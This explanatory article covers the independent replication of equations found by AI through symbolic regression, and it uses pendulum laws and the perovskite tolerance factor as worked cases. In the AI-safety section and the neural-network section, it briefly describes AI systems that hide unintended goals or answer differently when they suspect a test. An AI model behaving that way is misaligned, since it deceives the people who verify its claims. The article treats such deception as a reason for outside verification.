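# Independent replication of scientific laws proposed by AI

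## What it means to test a machine's law in another laboratory

In an independent replication of a scientific law proposed by AI, a separate group takes new measurements with its own instruments and tests the AI system's equation against them. Scientists have long tested one another's results this way. Anyone with a telescope can compare Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion with the sky, without trusting his character or following his reasoning. AI systems now propose equations too, and people often have no good way to check how a system reached its answer or whether it reported honestly. Testing the equation in another laboratory might make it less important to know these things.

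How another laboratory can test an AI system's finding depends largely on the form the finding takes. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, can learn to predict where a planet will be next month, but it does so using a mass of numerical settings that a reader can't interpret. An *explicit law* is a relation between measurable quantities, written as an equation that anyone can evaluate without the system that found it. Kepler's third law, for example, relates a planet's orbital period P to its average distance D from the Sun. If P is in years and D is in multiples of the Earth's distance, then P² = D³. Anyone with a calculator can use this equation to work out the length of Jupiter's year from its distance.

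### How a program finds an equation

Ordinary regression starts with a formula the researcher has picked, such as a straight line, and adjusts its constants to fit the data. In *symbolic regression*, a program searches for the formula itself by trying combinations of variables, constants and mathematical operators (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026). People did this by hand long before computers. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023), the paper on the popular program PySR, gives as examples Kepler and Max Planck, whose radiation law started as a formula that happened to fit the measurements.

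The earliest program of this kind to get far was BACON, which the cognitive scientist Patrick Langley developed in the late 1970s. Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, retrace its route to Kepler's third law. BACON starts with a column of distances and a column of periods. Both rise from Mercury outwards, so it tries their ratio, D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. The new column rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies again, and D³/P² comes out the same for every planet, within a tolerance for measurement error. With modern values the columns look like this:

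| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Many later programs search more blindly and much faster. They store each candidate formula as a tree of operators, swap branches between trees, make random changes, and keep the candidates that score well. The score has two parts, which *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) describes as one loss for error and one for complexity. In its simplest form:

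score = error + λ × length

A lower score is better. Length counts the symbols in the formula, and λ sets how much accuracy an extra symbol has to buy.

The formula's length is penalized because a long enough formula can fit any data. A polynomial with five adjustable constants fits all five planets in the table exactly, while Kepler's law is slightly off for Jupiter. But for Saturn, which is not in the table and lies at 9.54 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, Kepler's law correctly gives a period of 29.5 years, while the polynomial gives more than 50.

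The choice of λ is partly a matter of taste. PySR returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity and lets the user choose among them, as Kramer and colleagues explain. The Bayesian approach combines fit and complexity into a single measure of plausibility, so nobody has to balance the two by hand.

These methods work well on Kepler's third law. The program in *Unsupervised Symbolic Anomaly Detection* (2026) received 13 samples and no hint of the law. After about a minute, roughly 30% of the expressions it had learned were equivalent to Kepler's. When *Kozax* (2025) compared three programs on real observations, PySR recovered the correct equation, while an older tool returned longer formulas that fitted worse.

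In these rediscoveries, though, the experimenters knew the answer and had already picked out the right variables. Finding an unknown law in messy data is harder. Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo, who built a Bayesian program of this kind, found that above a certain level of noise it never recovered the equation that had generated the data, according to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*. Too many formulas fitted equally well. Searching the same data for longer does not help then, and someone has to make new measurements.

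### Four tests that people confuse

Suppose an AI system times pendulums of many lengths in its own laboratory and reports the law T = 2.04√L, where T is the time in seconds for one full swing and L is the length in metres. The true constant at the Earth's surface is close to 2.01. The reported constant is too high because the laboratory's ruler reads 97 centimetres for a true metre.

Someone who reruns the laboratory's code on its recorded data is attempting a *reproduction*, and gets 2.04. This would have caught a typing mistake or a search that gives a different answer on every run, but not the ruler's error, because that error is already in the recorded lengths.

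The laboratory might also have set aside a fifth of its swings before the search began and used this *held-out data* only to test the finished equation. A formula that has fitted accidents of the data used to find it fails this test, as the five-constant polynomial failed on Saturn. The pendulum law would pass, because the same ruler measured the held-out pendulums.

*Replication* requires newly collected data. If the same team hangs fresh pendulums a month later, it can find out whether the first result was a fluke or was caused by a passing disturbance, such as a draught. But it will still get 2.04 as long as it uses the same inaccurate ruler.

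In an *independent replication*, a group whose data, instruments and analysis do not depend on the proposer does the work. This group cuts a pendulum one metre long by its own ruler and times a hundred swings. The law predicts 204 seconds and the clock shows about 201, a gap that anyone with a stopwatch can see. (Independence comes in degrees: the second group may have bought its ruler from the same faulty batch.)

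The standard definitions in the United States come from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which the National Science Foundation commissioned at the direction of Congress. The report defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent computational results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and *replicability* as "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study has obtained its own data. It uses a third term, *generalizability*, for how far a result applies to other contexts or populations.

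The definition of replicability sets no condition on who collects the new data, so both the second batch of pendulums and the second laboratory would qualify. The word "independent" has to distinguish them. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) quotes the biostatistician Roger Peng and colleagues, who explained the difference in 2006: findings gain strength when multiple independent investigators replicate them with independent data, analytical methods, laboratories and instruments.

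Different fields use the same words with different meanings. Barba sorted the literature into authors who make no distinction between "reproduce" and "replicate", authors who use them roughly as the National Academies do, and authors who use them the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing, has used both of the last two conventions. It awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed, and until May 2020 a "replicated" badge meant that a different team had got the result with the author's own materials. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped ACM's definitions of the two words to match other fields, and the same badge now requires a different team with a different experimental setup.

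Measurement science has kept the opposite usage. In the international vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), "reproducibility" conditions include different locations, operators and measuring systems. IUPAC's *measurement reproducibility* (2025), an entry in the chemical union's compendium of terms, lists "between-laboratory precision" as an occasional synonym. So a chemist who says a measurement has good reproducibility may mean something close to independent replication, whereas a computer scientist would mean that the code runs.

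### Why AI safety researchers care

AI safety researchers approach replication as a question of trust, because a capable AI system may have picked up goals that its developers never intended, and may hide them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the danger lies mainly in agents, meaning systems that plan and act to achieve goals. They propose a non-agentic alternative, the "Scientist AI", designed to explain observations. Its world model generates theories to explain the data and keeps several at once, with a probability for each. Its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions.

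The proposal penalizes long theories, much as symbolic regression penalizes long formulas. A theory's prior probability, the weight it has before any data are considered, shrinks exponentially with the length of its description, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty, together with the demand for accurate prediction, to produce theories that people can read, much like the concise causal mechanisms that human scientists write in mathematics or in words. They also favor short theories because hidden instructions would make a theory longer and therefore less probable.

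The Scientist AI would suggest the experiments most likely to decide between its competing theories. People would perform or simulate them, and the results would go back into the data. People must therefore decide whether to build on each theory it produces, test it further or drop it.

Confidence in the system would not settle that decision. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal version of the safety case. It proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under stated assumptions about the training process and how rare such predictors are. But its definition of honesty allows for error, and the proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the system, also presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions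 in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). So a theory from a Scientist AI could be wrong even if the safety case succeeds, and if the case fails, the theory could also be designed to mislead.

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator that may produce misleading arguments and a neutral estimator that judges them. They trace this division of labour to the theory of proof systems, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. People would have to trust the estimator, which is part of the system, whereas a second laboratory is outside it.

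Other AI systems do run experiments. In automated laboratories, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Kramer and colleagues trace these laboratories back to Adam, a robot that tested its own hypotheses about gene function in the 2000s. They find few systems so far that both work autonomously and report their findings in the equations that scientists use. For such a system, the question of what counts as an independent test would be more pressing, because the system would have produced the evidence as well as the law.

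### The argument in five premises

The argument that a test in another laboratory can replace trust in an AI system applies to one law at a time. Someone could accept a pendulum equation because another laboratory had confirmed it, and still refuse to let the system that found it be used on a power grid.

1. **The equation contains everything a tester needs.** From the formula and the meaning and units of its symbols, another group can work out what it ought to measure. It needs no access to the system, its code or its training data.
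2. **Checking the equation is much easier than finding it.** The search may have gone through billions of formulas, and the tester has one to compare with measurements. How wide the gap is varies by field: Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive.
3. **The second laboratory's evidence does not depend on the system.** Its samples, instruments and analysis come from elsewhere, so neither a fault in the system nor a deception by it can shape the result.
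4. **Passing the test justifies relying on the law.** If the new measurements agree with the equation, people may use it for the purpose they had in mind.
5. **Some other laboratory can run the experiment.** At least one group outside the proposer's control has the equipment, materials, money and permission to do so.

Therefore people can accept the law without trusting the system that proposed it.

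## What an explicit equation hands over to a tester

According to premise 1, a formula and the meaning and units of its symbols give another group everything it needs for a test. The pendulum law T = 2.04√L comes close, but a laboratory that received only this line would still have questions. A testable claim has six parts:

1. The form of the equation. Here the period grows with the square root of the length.
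2. Its constants, here 2.04.
3. The units. For lengths in feet the constant would be 1.13.
4. The range of validity. The claim covers small swings at the Earth's surface. A pendulum released 60 degrees from the vertical takes about 7% longer.
5. The expected error, meaning how far a measurement may stray from the prediction before it counts against the law.
6. A procedure for measuring each input.

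Without the correct measuring procedure, a tester can mistakenly confirm a faulty law. A pendulum's length runs from the pivot to the centre of the weight. Suppose the second laboratory hangs a ball six centimetres across, with its centre exactly one metre down, but measures only to the top of the ball. It enters 0.97 metres into the faulty formula, which predicts 201 seconds for a hundred swings. The measured time is also 201 seconds, so the law passes because the tester's mistake happens to cancel the proposer's.

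The equation contains only the form and the constants. The proposer has to write down the other four parts separately, and may not realise that one of them matters.

### The perovskite tolerance factor

In chemistry, other groups have used a machine-found formula for years. Perovskites are crystals with the general formula ABX₃, named after the mineral CaTiO₃. A and B are positive ions, usually of metals, and X is a negative ion such as oxygen or iodine. Each B ion sits inside an octahedron of six X ions, the octahedra join at their corners, and the larger A ions fill the gaps. Chemists want new perovskites for solar cells and catalysts, but many combinations of elements crystallize in other structures.

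Whether a perovskite forms depends heavily on how well the ions fit together. Since the 1920s chemists have judged this with Victor Goldschmidt's tolerance factor, which compares the ions' radii:

t = (r_A + r_X) / (√2 × (r_B + r_X))

A value near 1 means that the A ion fills its gap well. *New tolerance factor to predict the stability of perovskite oxides and halides* (Bartel, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) tested this rule on 576 compounds that chemists had already made or tried to make. The rule sorted 74% of them correctly into perovskites and nonperovskites. Its weakness was that it misclassified about half of the nonperovskites as perovskites.

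They then searched for a better formula with SISSO (sure independence screening and sparsifying operator), a kind of symbolic regression. They supplied the ions' charges, radii and ratios of radii. The program combined these in up to three rounds of mathematical operations, which gave about three billion candidate formulas, and ranked the candidates by how cleanly each separated the two groups of compounds. For the best 100,000 the team looked for the cut-off values that sorted the compounds most accurately. The winner was:

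τ = r_X/r_B − n_A × (n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

Here n_A is the charge of the A ion and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula predicts a perovskite if τ is below 4.18.

Anyone can work this out for CaTiO₃. Robert Shannon's standard tables list radii of 1.34 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) for calcium, 0.605 for titanium and 1.40 for oxygen. Calcium has a charge of 2.

- r_X/r_B = 1.40/0.605 = 2.314
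- r_A/r_B = 1.34/0.605 = 2.215, whose logarithm is 0.795, and 2.215/0.795 = 2.785
- n_A × (n_A − 2.785) = 2 × (2 − 2.785) = −1.57
- τ = 2.314 + 1.57 = 3.88

That is below 4.18, so the formula correctly makes CaTiO₃ a perovskite.

Bartel and colleagues report that τ classifies 92% of the 576 compounds correctly. They used 460 of these to choose the formula and its threshold, so its 94% accuracy on the 116 held-out compounds is the better guide. They also tested τ on 918 double perovskites and related compounds from a database of known crystals. In a double perovskite, two different ions share the B position, and the team used the average of their radii in the formula. τ classified 91% of these compounds correctly, and 91% of all 1,034 compounds outside the training set.

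The 91% accuracy on double perovskites is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 918 compounds, 868 are perovskites, so labeling every compound a perovskite would have scored 95%. τ correctly classified 806 of the 868, which means it was right about only about 30 of the 50 nonperovskites. The 94% on the held-out compounds is better evidence, because the original collection was split much more evenly between perovskites and nonperovskites.

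τ is nevertheless unusually complete as a testable claim. Bartel and colleagues state which negative ions they covered (oxygen, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine) and define a perovskite by its corner-sharing octahedra, observed at ambient conditions. They give the expected error as a probability that falls as τ rises and passes 50% at the threshold. For the inputs, they specify Shannon's radii for an A ion with twelve neighbours and a B ion with six, a rule for settling the charges, and a rule that the larger positive ion is always A. The last rule is essential because swapping calcium and titanium would give a meaningless τ of about −17 that looks like overwhelming evidence for a perovskite. Bartel and colleagues also published the radii, charges, τ and observed class of all 576 compounds, so a newcomer can check the arithmetic for each one.

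### Why the table of radii matters

The ionic radii used to calculate τ are not measured directly, as the length of a pendulum is. X-ray diffraction measures the distance between the centres of two neighbouring ions, and the compiler of a table of radii has to decide how much of that distance belongs to each. If the compiler subtracts 0.14 Å from the radius of every negative ion and adds it to the radius of every positive one, all the predicted distances stay the same, but the ratios of the radii change, and τ depends on the radii only through their ratios.

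This became a practical problem when chemists turned to sulfides, in which sulfur takes the X position. In *Rethinking tolerance factor analysis for chalcogenide perovskites*, Turnley, Agarwal and Agrawal (2024) point out that Shannon derived his commonly used radii from oxides and fluorides. Metals share electrons with sulfur more than with oxygen, so these radii describe sulfides badly. Shannon later published a smaller table based on sulfides, in which sulfur has a radius of 1.70 Å instead of 1.84 Å.

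Turnley and colleagues tested Goldschmidt's t and the octahedral factor r_B/r_X, which predicts whether six X ions will fit around a B ion. They did not test τ. For 100 sulfides, mostly with structures from a computed database, the same octahedral factor formula correctly predicted the surroundings of the B ion in 49 cases with the oxide-based radii and in 91 with the sulfide-based radii.

Even with better radii, t did not reliably separate perovskites from other compounds. Among the compounds that passed the octahedral test, 21 of the 22 perovskites had a t between 0.865 and 0.965, but so did 20 nonperovskites. Turnley and colleagues had to add a third criterion, based on how strongly the elements attract electrons. Together, the three criteria correctly classified 18 of 24 perovskites and 75 of 76 other compounds, but these were the same 100 materials the researchers had used to set the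 limits.

The same thing happens to τ. The table below gives its value for five sulfides, first with Shannon's usual radii and then with 0.14 Å moved from sulfur to each metal. (The sulfide-based table is not exactly this shifted version, because it also fits the metals' radii to sulfide crystals.)

| Compound | Observed structure | τ, usual radii | τ, shifted radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaZrS₃ | perovskite | 4.11 | 3.71 |
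| SrZrS₃ | perovskite when made hot, otherwise needle-like | 4.33 | 4.02 |
| CaZrS₃ | perovskite | 4.55 | 4.32 |
| BaSnS₃ | needle-like | 4.17 | 3.70 |
| PbZrS₃ | needle-like | 4.25 | 3.91 |

SrZrS₃ and PbZrS₃ both cross the threshold of 4.18, although no predicted distance between a metal and a sulfur ion has changed. The shift corrects the classification of SrZrS₃ but makes that of PbZrS₃ wrong. Neither set of radii classifies all five compounds correctly. Bartel and colleagues did not claim that τ applies to sulfides, so these errors do not count against τ as they stated it.

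Bartel and colleagues tried a set of revised radii on 129 halides, which are compounds with fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine in the X position. Accuracy fell from 91% to 86%, and they recommended Shannon's values. The choice of radii was therefore part of their claim, but they stated it in the methods section, so someone who copied only the equation would have missed it.

This complicates the harshest score that another group has given τ. Garzón, Himanen and colleagues (2026), in *ML-guided screening of chalcogenide perovskites as solar energy materials*, collected 283 compounds without oxygen. They took the halides from Bartel's dataset and added sulfides and selenides. They ran SISSO on 80% of the compounds and obtained a new formula, which predicts a perovskite when the result is below 0.846:

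τ* = | (r_A + r_B)/r_X + | r_B/r_X − ln(r_A/r_B) | − (r_A/r_X)³ |

On the remaining 20%, Bartel's factor was 70.2% accurate and the new factor 91.2%. The percentages fit a test set of 57 compounds, of which Bartel's factor classified 40 correctly and the new factor 52. Both correctly classified 19 of the 23 perovskites. They differed on the other 34 compounds, where Bartel's factor misclassified 13 as perovskites and the new factor misclassified one.

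Garzón and colleagues scored their formula on data that they had not used to fit it. But they chose its five input quantities in an earlier step, repeated over random splits of the data, so some of the 57 may have influenced that choice. Bartel's factor also had an advantage, since many of the halides must have been in its training set.

The radii are the harder problem. Garzón and colleagues adopted the radii of Turnley and colleagues for sulfur, selenium, bromine and iodine, and kept Shannon's for fluorine and chlorine. They never state outright which radii they put into Bartel's factor. If they used the new ones throughout, they tested Bartel's equation with inputs that Bartel's instructions rule out. The errors are consistent with that explanation. τ wrongly passed 11% of nonperovskites in its original dataset, against 38% here. A smaller X ion or a larger B ion lowers the first term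 of τ, so more compounds pass. But the sulfides and selenides alone could also have caused the false positives. The 70.2% is therefore a poor measure of how well τ works as originally specified.

Even the radii behind the new formula are not entirely certain from the article. *Origins of chalcogenide perovskite instability* (Carr, Glinberg and colleagues, 2025) lists the sulfur radius in the Turnley approach as 1.70 Å. But Garzón and colleagues give the average A ion in their candidate sulfides a radius of 1.55 Å and a ratio to the X ion of 0.84, which implies a sulfur radius of about 1.84 Å. The equation alone would not reveal this discrepancy, but Garzón and colleagues have published their data and code, so a tester can look up the value they used.

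### New compounds at the threshold

Other groups have also applied τ to compounds that Bartel and colleagues did not have. In *Spin-Polarized Electronic Structure and Chemical Bonding Data for 2,500+ Halide Double Perovskites*, Walterbos, McEwan and colleagues (2026) used it to pick candidates for a large set of quantum-mechanical calculations. They started with 47,013 possible halide double perovskites, and filtering with τ left 11,823. They cite an accuracy of 84% for this family, lower than the 91% for double perovskites in general.

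Walterbos and colleagues also had to decide how to treat empty positions, which the formula doesn't cover. In some of these crystals every second B position is empty, and an empty position has no obvious radius. Counting the radius as zero let too many compounds through, and ignoring the empty positions let through too few. They ignored them and raised the threshold for this group to 5.46, the highest value among known examples. This small refit means their screening no longer tests the original claim for those crystals. In *Material exploration through active learning* (2026), the threshold is 4.3 for one study and 4.18 for another. So two papers that both report screening with τ may have applied different rules.

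New syntheses are a more direct test. Walterbos and colleagues describe five iodide double perovskites made by Kent, Morgan and colleagues (2023) in *Elusive Double Perovskite Iodides*. Only two fall within the τ threshold, but the other three exceed it by 0.02 or less. Since the predicted probability there is about 50%, these three small misses are only weak evidence against the formula. A tester who knew the threshold but not the probability would have counted three failures.

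"Stable" needs to be defined with the same care. *A High-Throughput Computational Dataset of Halide Perovskite Alloys* (2023) reports hundreds of compositions that pass the usual tests, including τ, but should decompose into other compounds according to calculations. Carr and colleagues, whose senior author is Bartel, explain that a crystal can be unstable because a different arrangement of the same atoms is more stable, or because it can decompose into different substances. They argue that tolerance factors address only the first kind of instability. Chemists have also made many perovskites that are slightly unstable according to calculations. So a calculated tendency to decompose is different from the outcome Bartel and colleagues set out to predict, which was whether anyone had observed the perovskite structure.

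### Laboratory skill that nobody has written down

The iodide Cs₂AgBiI₆ has a τ of 4.18, exactly at the threshold. Bartel and colleagues write the condition as "below 4.18" and Walterbos and colleagues as "4.18 or below", so the compound fails the first version and passes the second. For years the laboratory evidence seemed to support the version it fails. Chemists had made the compound as nanocrystals but never in bulk. When they tried to replace the bromine in the matching bromide with iodine, the material broke down before the replacement was complete. One laboratory reached about 34% iodine and another about 67%.

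*Synthesis of the Elusive Bulk Iodide Double-Perovskite Semiconductor, Cs2AgBiI6* (Horani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the first bulk samples of this iodide. The main obstacle was water, because the bromide powder picks up traces of moisture that set off the breakdown once iodine starts to enter. When the team heated the powder to 250 °C in an inert atmosphere before the exchange, the exchange went to completion, and the product then kept for months in dry conditions. Horani and colleagues think that moisture probably explains the earlier failures too. Chemists often describe the bromide as stable in air, and those who believed this would have had little reason to report that their powder had been exposed to air.

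The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the general problem its best-known formulation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins then documented it in laboratories. In the early 1970s he followed British groups trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one. Collins later studied a measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after being set in motion. A group in Moscow had reported very high values, and a Western laboratory obtained them only about twenty years later, after the two sides had visited each other.

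Skill of this kind affects τ's output as well as its inputs. Cs₂AgBiI₆ and its usual breakdown product give very similar X-ray patterns, and Horani and colleagues relied on a single peak to tell them apart. They suspect that an earlier report of a related iodide, Cs₂NaBiI₆, described the corresponding breakdown product. The training data for τ have a similar weakness, because Bartel and colleagues counted some compounds as nonperovskites after failed attempts to make them. A damp powder or an inexperienced chemist may have caused some of those failures.

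For premise 1, this means that even a claim with all six parts written out may not be enough. The second laboratory may need to talk to people who have done the experiment, or spend months finding out what they would have told it. If only the proposing system and its operators have done the experiment, asking them for help also makes the replication less independent.

### Why not publish a neural network instead?

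Anyone can test a published neural network on fresh data too. Garzón and colleagues took a network that another group had trained to predict whether a perovskite crystal could be made, and ran it without retraining on 54 candidate structures. All the known sulfide and selenide perovskites scored above 0.88 on its scale from 0 to 1, although some of them may have been in its training data. A second laboratory could now try to make the untested candidates and count the successes without understanding how the network works.

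This objection is largely right. An independent test requires predictions that the proposer has fixed in advance, and a network with published settings can supply them. The network may also be more accurate than an equation, and if it takes only a chemical formula as input, the tester doesn't have to choose radii. But an equation is easier to test, and it gives the tester a good deal of information before the test begins.

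The equation is plainly easier to use than the network here. To calculate τ, a tester needs three radii, a charge and a calculator. The network requires a full crystal structure for every compound, and for compounds that nobody has made, Garzón and colleagues had to generate the structures with a second AI model. *Pipeline*, the online guide to their code, adds an optional step to refine these structures, and that step requires a graphics processor and an access key for a third model. The tester must either trust or check each extra program. If the network runs only on the proposer's own computers, the proposer could also alter it between tests, or a deceptive system could answer differently when it suspected a test. Either a downloaded copy of the network or a printed equation removes that danger.

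A tester can also use an equation to check extreme cases on paper. As the A and B ions approach the same size, r_A/r_B approaches 1, its logarithm approaches zero and τ grows without limit, so the formula rules out a perovskite. Bartel and colleagues note that this makes chemical sense, because ions of similar size tend to occupy similar positions, and a perovskite needs two different kinds of position.

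A tester can also use algebra to find a limit on which compounds can pass. The quantity x/ln(x) is smallest when x is about 2.72, so for a given B and X the most favorable A ion has 2.72 times the radius of B. If that A ion has a charge of 1, τ can never be lower than r_X/r_B + 1.72, so such a compound can pass only if r_B/r_X is at least 0.41. Geometry gives almost the same limit, 0.414, for fitting six X ions around a B ion. Nobody gave SISSO that number, so the agreement is modest evidence for the formula. A tester could look for a similar limit in a network by trying thousands of inputs, but would not know for certain what the network does between them.

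Units and sensitivity are just as easy to inspect. The radii enter τ only as ratios, so a tester can use ångströms or nanometres, provided all three radii are in the same unit. If r_X alone changes by some amount, τ changes by that amount divided by r_B. For BaZrS₃, lowering the radius of sulfur from 1.84 to 1.70 Å would therefore lower τ by 0.19, while the compound is only 0.07 from the threshold. A tester can see from this that the choice of radius table matters more than the margin, and can settle on a table before mixing any powders.

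The formula also shows where a test would be most informative. Bartel and colleagues found 99% agreement with experiment among the 200 compounds with τ below 3.31 or above 5.92. It would be a serious surprise if a new compound at 3.2 did not form a perovskite, while one at 4.2 might or might not. A network that outputs accurate probabilities can guide the choice of compounds in the same way.

The equation may still be false, and the data allow others. Two groups used SISSO on overlapping data and arrived at formulas as different as τ and τ*. Bartel and colleagues also tried other choices of input, which gave quite different formulas that were 89% and 90% accurate, compared with 92% for τ. They admit that the role of the charge n_A is hard to interpret. Adding a second number alongside τ raised accuracy to 95%, but they kept the single number because it was simpler and easier to interpret.

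## How much easier checking a law is than finding it

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes by comparing it with the printed clues and confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Premise 2 depends on a gap of this kind, called the *generator-verifier asymmetry*, in which checking a proposed answer takes much less effort than finding it. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* and points out that some tasks have almost no such gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.

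*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to how much searching is needed to find an answer. Anyone who can check answers can find one by testing candidates one by one, but a hard puzzle has too many candidates to test. Whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is still unknown, and is called the P versus NP question.

A sudoku check is also final, because it settles whether the grid is a solution. Mathematicians can get the same finality from a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error report within seconds. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) explains why this method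 does not carry over to natural science in general. Scientists have to test a law of nature by taking measurements, because they have no agreed set of axioms from which to prove it. Quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other.

Measurements can't settle whether a law is true the way a check settles whether a sudoku is solved correctly. One genuine exception refutes a universal law, but no number of successes proves it, because the next case might be the exception. The philosopher Karl Popper based an account of science on this difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarizes. He also accepted that in practice a single conflicting result isn't enough to reject a law, since a faulty measurement can look like an exception. For example, if a tester measures a pendulum's length only to the top of the ball, a correct law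 will appear to be about 1.5% wrong.

### The cost of finding a formula

A program can write any formula as a list of symbols. With n symbols to choose from, there are n^k possible lists of length k. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, used eight symbols: one variable, an adjustable constant, the four arithmetic operations, powers and reciprocals. Eight symbols give 32,768 lists of length 5 and more than a billion of length 10.

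Most of these lists are invalid or duplicates. Two plus signs followed by an x do not make a formula, and x + a is the same formula as a + x. Up to length 10, Bartlett and colleagues found 5.2 million valid formulas, of which 134,234 were distinct. (They put the total number of lists at about 168 million, which is lower than n^k gives for eight symbols.) The distinct formulas are few enough for a computer to examine every one. Their program adjusted the constants in each formula to fit the data, starting from up to 30 different points to avoid missing the best values.

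They applied the method to two existing astronomical datasets, looking for a formula that gives the expansion rate of the universe at different past times. About 40 formulas scored better than the standard one, the Friedmann equation, on a measure that combined accuracy with brevity, so these data do not single it out. Computing alone had narrowed millions of formulas to about 40, but astronomers would need better observations to choose among them.

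The search for a law needs no new experiments, but someone has to collect the data it starts from. The search for the perovskite factor τ started from 576 compounds that chemists had made or tried to make over many years. A fair comparison should count that work as part of finding τ. A second laboratory can often check a law with far fewer new measurements, depending on how small an error it wants to detect.

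### How many measurements a test needs

Suppose the law's prediction is off by δ under the conditions the tester has chosen. Noise makes single measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of σ. If the tester takes n measurements and averages their differences from the prediction, that average has a smaller standard deviation, σ/√n.

The tester first decides how large an average difference will count against the law. If the law is correct, the average difference scatters around zero and falls more than z_α/2 × σ/√n from zero with probability α, which is the risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, z_α/2 is 1.960.

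The test also needs enough *power*, the probability that it detects an error of a given size. If the law is wrong by δ, the average scatters around δ instead of zero. The probability of missing the error is β if δ lies z_β × σ/√n beyond the cut-off. For 90% power, β is 10% and z_β is 1.282. Adding the two distances gives

δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ/√n

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × σ²/δ²

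With these values the squared sum is about 10.5, so detecting a deviation of half the noise (δ = σ/2) takes about 42 measurements, and detecting one of a tenth of the noise (δ = σ/10) takes about 1,050. For a stricter standard of 1% false alarms and 95% power, *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives a squared sum of 17.8, which raises the 42 measurements to about 71.

The tester has to choose δ, and a sensible choice is the smallest error that would matter to someone using the law. No number of measurements can rule out every error, because a smaller δ always requires a larger n. Averaging removes noise that varies from one measurement to the next, but not a constant error like that of the inaccurate ruler.

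A well-designed experiment can avoid most of these measurements. The faulty pendulum law T = 2.04√L is wrong by about 0.03 seconds per swing for a pendulum one metre long. If a person with a stopwatch makes errors of about 0.2 seconds, they need roughly 470 timings of single swings by the formula. But timing a hundred swings together increases the deviation to about 3 seconds while the stopwatch error stays at 0.2 seconds, so one timing is enough.

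Having an equation to test also reduces the number of measurements needed. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for comparing two groups of measurements, such as treated and untreated patients, which has an extra factor of 2 because both averages are noisy. Detecting a difference of σ/2 then takes 84 measurements in each group, or 168 in all. A tester with an equation needs only 42, because the equation gives one of the two values being compared exactly.

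The best support for premise 2 is that n does not depend on how many formulas the search went through. Allowing one more symbol makes the search about eight times larger but adds no work to measuring a given deviation. Extra input quantities do make testing more work, though. Testing a law with three inputs at three values of each means covering 27 combinations, which takes 1,134 measurements at 42 per combination.

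### When most proposed laws are false

A single test can be cheap and still leave a law probably false, if most of the laws that reach the laboratory are false. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 laws and 1 in 100 is true. The tests have a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a true law passes 95% of the time. They have 90% power, so a false law passes 10% of the time. Each law that passes goes on to another independent test:

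| Tests passed | True laws left | False laws left | Probability that a remaining law is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| One | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Two | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Three | 86 | 10 | 90% |

After one passed test, a law is still ten times more likely to be false than true. Each pass multiplies the odds of truth by 95/10, or 9.5, so three passes turn odds of 1 to 99 into odds of nearly 9 to 1. This calculation holds only if the tests are independent, because a fault shared by all of them could make the same false law pass each time. It also assumes that the false laws are wrong by at least δ, since laws with smaller errors pass more often.

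The whole programme takes about 11,300 tests, and nearly nine-tenths of them are in the first round. At 42 measurements per test, the laboratories would make more than 470,000 measurements to end up with 86 true laws and 10 false ones.

If the system becomes less selective and only 1 in 10,000 of its proposed laws is true, a law that passes three tests has only an 8% chance of being true. After five passes, the chance is 89%. Laboratories may be able to run two extra tests on a promising law, but the first round is a larger problem because they would have to test about 10,000 laws for each true one, instead of 100.

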